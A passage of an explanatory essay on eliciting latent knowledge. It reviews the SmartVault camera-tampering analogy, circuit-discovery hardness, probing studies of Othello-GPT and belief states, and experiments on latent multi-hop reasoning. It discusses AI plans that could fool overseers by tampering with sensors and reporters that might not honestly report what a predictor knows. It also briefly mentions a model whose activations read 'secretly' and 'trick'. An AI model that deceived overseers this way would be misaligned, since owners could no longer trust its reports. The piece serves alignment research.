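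In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to a diamond appearing on camera, primes to videos in which the diamond really is there, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Nearly all randomly chosen numbers that pass are prime, so the test seems reliable. But suppose an AI system searches for a number above 100 that always passes and is also divisible by 11. No prime fits, so the search can only return a Carmichael number, and the first one it reaches is 561. A search for plans that look good on camera could select tampering in the same way if the other requirements are hard to meet without it.

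Someone who had only the Fermat test could inspect every step of it on 561 without finding one that represents a factor. The backward pass doesn't help either, because the calculation has no variable for "prime". Christiano says that in such a case the predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether anyone has tampered, and couldn't answer honestly even if it tried.

He doesn't use this to excuse reporters for missing answers the predictor never computed. He argues that while "knowledge" remains so vague, excluding these cases by definition makes it easy to exclude other failures too, and that the owner loses the diamond however the failure is classified. If no efficient test for tampering exists, rewarding honesty in training can't help, because there is no honest reporter for gradient descent to find. Studying the network's internals would fail for the same reason.

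Good tests for primes do exist. The Rabin–Miller test starts from the Fermat calculation and looks at smaller powers. If n is prime, the only numbers whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and −1. For n = 561 and a = 2, the 560th power leaves remainder 1, and so does the 280th, but the 140th leaves 67. Since 67² leaves 1 and 67 is neither 1 nor −1, 561 can't be prime. The test takes hardly any more work than the Fermat test.

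So the example supports a worry that a way to tell two mechanisms apart may be hard to find, but it doesn't show that telling them apart can be impossible. In 2022 Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms with no known efficient way to distinguish them. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for centuries before they found fast tests without its blind spot in the 1970s, and no one knows how to turn the Fermat test into one of these automatically. A training process might likewise find an accurate predictor long before it found a reporter that could tell real diamonds from faked pictures. Christiano would be reassured if the stronger test could be written with fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test has, because that would suggest the stronger test is no harder to learn.

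He thought there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering. The claim matters to the Alignment Research Center because checking which explanation lies behind a particular output is one of three steps in its plan for solving ELK, as described in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*.

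Christiano says that the analogy with the vault is weak in one respect. Primality has little internal structure, whereas a theft has a route, a time and a missing diamond. A predictor that can forecast a doctored picture in detail probably has to represent some of that structure. He suggests trying to show that a predictor with such detailed understanding can't be in the same position as the Fermat test, and then monitoring real systems for that understanding.

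### Searching a network for the part that matters

Even if an efficient reader exists, it may be hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to locate the neurons behind a network's behavior in multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form a large part of transformers.

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons. It is sufficient for an input if removing every other neuron leaves the network's output on that input unchanged. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even for a single input, so no fast method works for every network unless P = NP. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of ten, too many to check one by one.

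The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes one run, but checking it on every input to a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs would take more than a billion. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the all-inputs version is complete for a class of problems that theorists believe is harder still.

Under standard assumptions, the paper rules out methods that researchers often hope for, which would make such problems manageable whenever some quantity stays small. This result covers many quantities, including the network's depth and the size of the circuit. For example, a method of this type might find a circuit of k neurons in a network of n in 2ᵏ × n steps, which is only about ten million steps for ten neurons among 10,000. The paper also rules out several kinds of approximate answer. Finding small sets of neurons whose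 removal changes the output is similarly hard.

Like Cooper's, these are worst-case results, and they hold for the same reason. *Hard to Explain* (2024) relies on the fact that any circuit of logical operations can be turned into a multilayer perceptron without growing too much. A network can therefore contain a logic puzzle, and a method that has to work on every network has to work on those networks too. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have a structure that makes the problem easier, but say the evidence so far is against it. They point out that existing search methods often find circuits that include unnecessary neurons or that stop matching the network on new inputs. One would expect these failures if the problem were hard in practice, but also if many behaviors had no small circuit.

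Some questions are easy, such as finding a sufficient circuit together with one neuron it can't do without. Adolfi and colleagues show that this can be done quickly. One can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed was essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal, though many of that circuit's other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which also delete one component at a time, solve this easier problem.

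An honest reporter may not need a minimal circuit. It can read 10,000 irrelevant activations and still answer correctly, as long as it reads the relevant ones and uses them properly. The hardness results matter more to someone who wants a short account of which neurons the answer came from.

Single neurons that respond to a concept are also easy to find. For tampering, we look for neurons whose activation reaches some threshold on every video with tampering and on no video without it. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 labeled videos, this takes 1,000 runs of the network and ten million comparisons. The search finds the answer if a single neuron holds it, but finds nothing if the answer is spread over many neurons that each respond to several things.

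## Where trained networks hold answers that are spread out

Worst-case proofs cover every network that someone could build, but training produces only some of these. To find out where trained networks keep their answers, researchers use small tasks with known answers, so they can check exactly what a reader has to do to recover the answers from the network.

### Othello boards in the wrong coordinates

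Two people play Othello with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Placing a disc flips any straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's own color. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves by training on the move lists of random games. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board.

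*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this network and used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and probes with a hidden layer did well, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

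| Method | Squares right at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state of each square at that move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer, same labels | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because color depends on two things at once. Write m = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and m = −1 for one that doesn't. Write t = 1 when Black is about to move and t = −1 when White is. With 1 for black and −1 for white,

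color = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t equals this product in all four cases, and the same is true of the corridor light with two switches. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the color of every disc would get roughly 73 percent right, close to the linear probe's accuracy.

The network stores the state of each square along a direction that a linear probe can read. To get the square's color, a reader must multiply that reading by whose turn it is. The answer looked spread out because researchers were using the wrong coordinates. Nanda and colleagues give another example, a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. This is a nonlinear code for distance, but a network that computes gravity needs the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity.

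The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding its "mine" direction to the activations, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and reports more evidence that such models learn the board layout.

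Late in the game, from about move 30, the probes become less accurate, and the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the board. With few empty squares left, most of them are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole board to predict well. Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether it skips the full computation because a shortcut is enough or uses the shortcut because the full computation is difficult. Editing its internal representation of the board still changes its late-game predictions, so it still uses the board to some extent.

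### Many rules behind one board

A network's board state can be easy to read even when the computation behind it is messy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that follows a rule about four neighboring squares. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This is reasonable because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But the rule doesn't depend on whose discs they were, so it can be wrong when the move flipped a different line. Other parts of the network then have to outweigh it.

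Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when the neurons were removed.

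Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move can be legal because of a particular line of discs, such as a diagonal. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one line and measured how often the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value. This happened in 5.8 percent of positions where that line made the move legal, and in 1.5 percent of positions where a different line did. The neurons contribute, but in most positions something else keeps the probability from falling that far, and the researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

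A reporter that only has to describe the board can ignore all this and read the 64 squares. But if someone asked *why* the network expects a certain move, the reporter would have to trace many overlapping rules, some of which nobody has identified. ARC most wants answers to this kind of question about the camera.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Othello has a definite board, but the SmartVault predictor has to deal with uncertainty. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that have to infer a hidden state from incomplete evidence.

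Their data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states at random and produces a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. One simple example produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle.

The observer's belief state is the posterior over the hidden states. Write it as a list of probabilities η. For each symbol x there is a table T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i produces x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer updates to

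η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After 1 and then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next symbol has a 50 percent chance of being 0. But if it is 0, the symbol after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases even though its current forecast is the same for both.

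Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two processes and fitted a linear map from each network's activations to the correct belief states. The activations came from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, a two-dimensional projection of the final layer's 64 numbers matched the belief states, including the fractal pattern that theory predicts. The map also worked on the 80 percent of the data they hadn't used to fit it, and the pattern collapsed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

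The other process produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and no single layer represented them all. A single linear map recovered the belief states from the activations of every layer joined into one list. Distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol forecasts explained only 31 percent.

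Shai and colleagues' explanation is that the final layer needs only what affects the next symbol. The network can lose other distinctions there, as long as some earlier layer keeps them for use later in the sequence. A probe that reads all the layers together can recover the answer without difficulty. But a researcher who trains a separate probe on each layer, as Poulis and colleagues did for truth, would wrongly conclude that the network lacks the answer.

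A longer list of activations also gives the map more to work with, so the map might do some of the computation itself. The map's error fell as the network's predictions improved, which suggests that training contributed. But in the experiments with interacting agents in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a linear map explained at least 83 percent of the variation in beliefs before the network had any training, and at least 99.8 percent afterwards. As with the untrained sentence encoders described earlier, training accounts for only part of what the map recovers.

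Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a linear code either. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Gradient descent seems to favor linear codes, at least in these small networks, but ARC wants methods that work even when it doesn't.

Later work has moved closer to ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used a hidden variable with eight states to steer one language model's text, then trained another model on it. A linear map could read the second model's beliefs about the variable, though they were noisier than an ideal observer's.

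*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that when several independent hidden factors produce the data, transformers give each factor its own set of directions, at right angles to the others. This saves a lot of space because ten probabilities are enough to describe ten independent yes-or-no facts, even though the facts have 1,024 combinations. Each fact is then localized, but the probability that all ten are true is spread out, because it is the product of the ten probabilities, which a linear probe can't compute.

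### Direction in one place and strength in another

Even when the finished belief sits in one layer, earlier layers may hold only parts of it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers build the Mess3 beliefs. The attention step, which brings in information from earlier symbols, adds a separate correction for each symbol:

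partial belief = starting belief + sum over symbols of (belief from that symbol alone − starting belief)

In one network, a symbol's influence was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, so a symbol five steps back had about 5 percent of its original influence. The sum of these influences also forms a fractal, but it differs from the fractal of the correct beliefs because adding separate corrections ignores how one symbol changes the meaning of another. A small multilayer perceptron, the next part of the layer, turns this partial belief into the correct one. Anyone who reads the activations before the perceptron has to do that conversion themselves.

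*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports a stranger division of labor. A hidden cause has two effects, each of which matches it with a probability that depends on the context. If that probability is 0.8, seeing one positive effect makes a positive cause 80 percent likely, and seeing two makes it 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 percent, likely.

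The 45 trained networks have about 4,000 parameters each. After the attention step, one coordinate of the activations shows whether the evidence points to a positive or a negative cause, and is near zero when the two effects disagree. But it has about the same value for one positive effect as for two, because attention averages the evidence instead of adding it up. This coordinate alone therefore doesn't show whether the probability of a positive cause is 80 or 94 percent.

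Most of the missing strength comes from a routine step at the end of the network, which divides the activations by their overall size. The activations are smaller after two effects than after one, so the division stretches the belief coordinate further. A reader has to combine the coordinate with the size of the whole list of activations:

strength of belief ∝ belief coordinate / size of the activations

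Where the researchers had withheld the relevant combinations of effects from training, the mechanism was less exact, and the belief after two effects was too weak. When they pushed the activations along the belief coordinate, the networks' predictions for the cause and for the unseen effect changed together, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The networks therefore use the coordinate as a belief even though it holds only part of one. Mohammadpour and Franke warn that the results don't transfer directly to large models.

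### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The transformer represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by adding angles.

Take 5 + 4 with remainders after division by 7, where the answer is 2. On a circle with seven positions, each step is 360 / 7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn and 102.9 degrees, or two steps. A network that stores the sine and cosine of each angle can do this by multiplying:

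cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

With the numbers filled in, this is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On one circle, the neighbors of the right answer also score fairly well. A second circle with steps twice as large separates them from it.

| Candidate | First circle | Second circle | Total |
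|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The answer is now spread over four numbers, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Each candidate's score is still a weighted sum of these four numbers, so a linear readout can recover the answer once the network has done the multiplication.

Other questions about the same sum can be harder, such as whether the remainder is even. Going round the first circle, the answer switches between yes and no six times, but a weighted sum of the numbers from these two circles can change sign at most four times, so no linear probe on them can get every case right. On a third circle, with steps three times as large as on the first, the remainders come in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. The even ones are next to each other on the circle, so a straight line separates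 them from the odd ones.

A network could find the remainder with the first two circles or with the third one alone, and its predictions would be equally good. But only the third circle makes the answer to "is it even?" localized, and the training objective does not favor the circle that suits the questions people later ask. A slightly more powerful reader can get around this by working out the remainder first and then looking it up in a table of seven entries.

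Large language models seem to add less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. In an invented example, a model adding 37 + 25 might have some neurons that favor results between 55 and 69 and others that favor results ending in 2. Only 62 fits both patterns, but no neuron holds 62. If the model is about to write the sum, it has to combine these signals itself, and a reader can look for the total in a late layer. If the sum affects the output only through its range or its last digit, the model might never combine the signals, and the reader would have to combine them instead.

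### Content that a language model can put into words

Instead of looking for the answer to one question, a 2026 study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for everything a model is ready to talk about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the final layer, at the current position and later in the text, and averages this over positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. The lens then scores every word by

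softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here h is the list of activations, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves those that hold in general.

The top words often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, they included "halfway" and "done". In a model prone to writing malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". The paper calls the combinations of a few of these word directions the J-space. It compares the J-space to the global workspace, from the neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

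The lens can read answers in the J-space with very little computation and no labeled examples, but most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. With the J-space blocked, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost much of its capacity for more complex reasoning. So a lot of useful computation, including some factual recall, doesn't pass through the J-space, and the lens can't read it.

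Content outside the J-space isn't necessarily spread out. A feature for a word's part of speech could lie along one direction without making the model likely to mention grammar. An ordinary probe with labeled examples could find that feature, but researchers would have to know what to look for. If "stolen" doesn't appear among the lens's top words, the model may still represent the theft in a form the lens can't detect. The basic lens also covers only concepts that match a single token (a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary), so it could miss a concept such as a doctored camera feed.

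The SmartVault's predictor produces video instead of words, but a similar lens could look for directions that tend to affect what appears on screen. Averaging might help, because in most videos a stolen diamond leads to an empty pedestal. The lens could find a direction for "diamond gone" from these ordinary thefts, then read it when the camera shows a false picture. This would work only if the predictor represents hidden thefts the same way as visible ones. The "lazy" predictor, which stops tracking the real diamond, doesn't represent hidden thefts at all.

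### Which answers researchers find

Researchers publish the mechanisms they find, so the published cases probably make localized answers look more common than they are. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose that a fifth of the answers in a network are localized, and that researchers find 80 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest. For every 100 answers, they would find 16 that are localized and 8 that aren't, so two thirds of the published cases would be localized.

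Singh and colleagues' count is more informative than a single successful example because it covers every neuron in layer 5, including the 1,135 whose trees fell short of the threshold. But layer 5 is one of the two layers where simple rules fit best.

The choice of tasks adds to the bias. Othello, short hidden processes and modular addition are popular because researchers can calculate the right answer. The networks also have plenty of room to store it. The beliefs for Mess3, for example, need only two of 64 dimensions. Shai and colleagues expect that the full belief state for a board game or natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network would have to compress it, and Shai and colleagues don't know what it would keep. Factoring is one possible form of compression, but it is exact only when the factors are independent.

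*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a way to search pretrained language models for belief states without knowing the hidden states in advance, and a test for telling real belief states from artifacts. Such searches would give better evidence about how common localized answers are if researchers also reported how often they found nothing.

Failed searches are also hard to interpret, since they can make localized answers look spread out. If nobody had tried "mine" and "yours" as labels, Othello-GPT might still be a standard example of a network that stores the board nonlinearly.

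## Answers that language models could derive but have not derived

A search inside a network can also fail because the network doesn't contain the answer. Language models are good for studying this, since researchers can teach a model two facts, check that it has learned both, and then ask for a third that follows from them.

### Birth dates that a model can state but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, has a degree in communications and works at Meta. Each person had five biographies, worded differently and with the sentences in random order. After some practice with questions, the models could correctly state almost every birth date and 98 percent of the degree subjects.

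The researchers then asked the models questions whose answers follow from these facts, such as whether Anya's birth month is even-numbered. They also gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked about the scores. They trained the models on questions about up to 50,000 people and tested them on the other 50,000, whose biographies were also in the training data. Some models always answered directly, while others learned to write down the relevant fact, such as "October", before answering.

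| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What remainder does the subject's score leave after division by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two people has the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

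The last column shows that the models had both premises, the person's subject and its score, but they could hardly use the subject without writing it down. Models that had practiced writing facts down still got only 55.0 percent right when they had to compare two subjects directly.

Direct answers about months were much better, but they took a lot of training. Although there are only 12 months to sort into two groups, accuracy was 60.4 percent after training on 2,500 people, or about 200 for each month. It took 50,000 people to reach 95.3 percent. So a network can learn to give a derived answer directly, and it may compute an answer later in training that it didn't compute earlier.

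Once a model has written down the month, the remaining step is easy. After training on 10,000 people, one model wrote down the correct month 91.0 percent of the time. It scored 94.2 percent on the final answer, close to the 95.5 percent (0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5) it would have scored by always answering correctly in those cases and guessing in the rest.

GPT-4 had a similar problem in 2023. It could correctly recall 99 percent of the birth dates for a set of celebrities. But when it had to compare two dates without writing them out, it was right 71.1 percent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 percent of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. It did not have this problem when the numbers were in the prompt. Given two numbers up to 12, it could tell whether their sum was even without writing the sum.

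In 2023, Berglund and colleagues named an extreme case the "reversal curse", in which a model learns that A is B but can't get from B back to A. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could almost never name a person from their attributes unless the training text had put attributes before the name. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8 percent of the time. The weights still determine the answer in such cases. To find who was born on a given date, someone could ask Allen-Zhu and Li's models for the birth date of each of the 100,000 people and pick out the match.

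### Two facts learned apart

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can chain two new facts. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay comes from a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact, but never put both facts of a pair in one document. For 450 pairs, they also trained the models on a question that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to chain facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

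The models did well when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they remembered the individual facts. Llama and Qwen, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, gave the correct city about the same probability as a city from another pair. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the two-hop curse.

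One possible cause is the order of the layers. A transformer goes through its layers once for each word it writes, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, but this didn't help.

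The failure had limits. Models could chain two new facts to some extent if both had appeared in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. They could also chain a new fact to one they already knew. In a test of this, a model learned that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favorite language. Llama recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones. It would have scored about 64 percent if it had chained them whenever it had both, but it scored about 20 percent.

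A later study, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), suggests what goes wrong when a model is fine-tuned on a changed fact, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship. The model answers "Japan" when asked for the person's country, but is often wrong when asked for the head of state of that person's country. Shi compared the activations at the words that describe the country with the original model's activations when it reads a country's name in a neutral sentence. In layer 24 of a 28-layer model, the activations at the description were closer to those for the new entity than to those for the old one in only 38 percent of the questions.

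Shi then replaced those activations with the ones for the new entity and changed nothing else. Across several ways of training this model, accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 54 percent. Putting in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. So the model could take the second step once it had the first result in a form that its later layers could use. Shi also added a term to the training loss that pulls the two sets of activations together:

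‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h stands for the activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e stands for the original model's activations when given "Japan". With this term, accuracy on 213 such questions rose from 30 to 71 percent, above the 54 percent the model achieved on the same chains with its original facts.

Other work also locates the problem in how the network stores the linking fact. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) made chaining work in artificial settings by adding examples that map the linking entity to itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when chaining fails, the lower layers build the linking entity correctly, but the upper layers have mostly learned to turn it into an output.

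This complicates reading a model's answer from its activations. A probe could find "Japan" just before the model says it, but find the old country at the point where the model would have used it in reasoning.

### Longer chains in frontier models

Chaining is easier for facts from a model's original training, but it is harder to test with those facts because the model may have seen the combined answer in training or may guess it from an association. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen her name near "United States" can get this right without working out the year. The paper therefore leaves out questions whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

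In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) reduces the risk by linking unrelated facts through numbers. One question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-step question asks for the motto of the Nth state to join the Union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. Selenium's atomic number is 34, the 34th state is Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

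The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These carry no information but give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with numbers | Three steps | Three steps, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

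GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions and 3.9 percent of the three-step ones correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. Progress also isn't uniform, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

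The number of sequential steps seems to matter more than the number of facts. Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and an atomic number, 85.7 percent of the time. When it then had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right only 7.3 percent of the time.

These results weaken the conclusion, which the two-hop curse might suggest, that a model can't combine stored facts unless it writes out the steps. Strong models now combine facts from their original training fairly often without writing out the steps. The filler numbers add no facts and come after the question, so the extra correct answers depend on computation done after the model has read the question. For Gemini's three-step questions, at least 16 of every 34 correct answers depend on this later computation.

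### Planets without a force law

A predictor can also leave a useful quantity uncomputed because another one serves its forecasts better. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts were extremely accurate. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law, which gives the gravitational force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r:

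F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers tested what the network could learn easily, rather than probing its activations. They fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet in our solar system, and gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points. A network that already computed forces should need few examples. This network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly, whereas a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well from the same examples.

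In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its outputs followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the outputs of the method that was given the true state.

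That comparison is a little unfair to the network. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The path therefore gives very little information about the size of the force, whereas the simple method received the masses directly. The first test avoids this problem because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and still got a formula unlike Newton's. The evidence that the network doesn't readily produce forces is good, though the five strange formulas are the weaker part of it.

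Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. They trained transformers on a simpler version with one planet and a fixed sun, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then used linear probes to look for the force and the measurements of the orbit's ellipse. The figures below are approximate shares of the variation that the probes explained.

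| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network has to compute the planet's acceleration. With 100, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which gives better long-range forecasts because it is less sensitive to noise. The training objective then doesn't reward computing the force.

In Liu and colleagues' units, the force on a planet of unit mass is 1/r², so it is 1 / (0.36 + 0.64) = 1 at position (0.6, 0.8) and 1/4 at (1.2, 1.6). Each network receives the position as input, so a reader that can square, add and divide could get the force from the activations of either one. The force is therefore an uncomputed answer that takes almost no work to finish.

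Even if a probe can read a representation, the network may not use it to learn something new. Vafa and colleagues took a transformer trained on Othello and fine-tuned it on 100 positions at a time, each with a random yes-or-no label. If the network built on its knowledge of the board, it would give the same label to two move orders that lead to the same position. It scored 0.703 on a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network without Othello training did just as well (0.708). The Othello-trained network tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. Othello training did help with a more natural question, raising accuracy on which color had more discs from 75 to 96 percent.

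Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, but didn't say that those 10 numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor, even though Newton's law is in every physics textbook they trained on. Perhaps the word "force" would have been enough to make them use the law.

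### When the question starts the computation

If asking a model a question can cause it to compute the answer, a correct reply doesn't show that the model had already computed it. This applies to ELK because the reporter receives the question and can finish an inference that the predictor left undone, such as working out whether a guard will catch the thief.

An owner who gets the right answer may not care whether the predictor or the reporter worked it out. But an owner who scans the predictor's activations for signs of trouble, without asking specific questions, will miss anything that is derived only in response to a question. A reporter that derives its answers may also pass tests that need two steps of reasoning and fail in a real vault where the answer needs four.

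Researchers can separate the two cases by controlling when they ask the question. In most language models, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the question does not affect what the model computes at earlier words.

The simplest test doesn't require access to the activations. Researchers put the facts in the prompt and add 300 filler numbers, either between the facts and the question or after the question. The filler should help in both places if the model derives answers before it sees the question, but only after the question if it derives them only when asked. A gain from filler after the question could also come from more time to retrieve a stored answer, so this test isn't conclusive on its own.

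A more direct test uses Shi's method of swapping activations. Suppose a text says that the thief will reach the east exit at 9:05, that a guard will be there from 9:00 to 9:10, and that nobody guards the west exit. After the model reads this, researchers replace its activations for the thief's exit with those from a text that says "west". They ask whether the guard catches the thief only after the swap. In separate runs with the same swap, they ask which exit the thief uses.

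| Exit, when asked | Does the guard catch the thief? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| West | No | The model worked out the answer after the question |
| West | Yes | The model had already worked it out and stored it |
| East | Yes or no | The swap missed a copy of the original exit |

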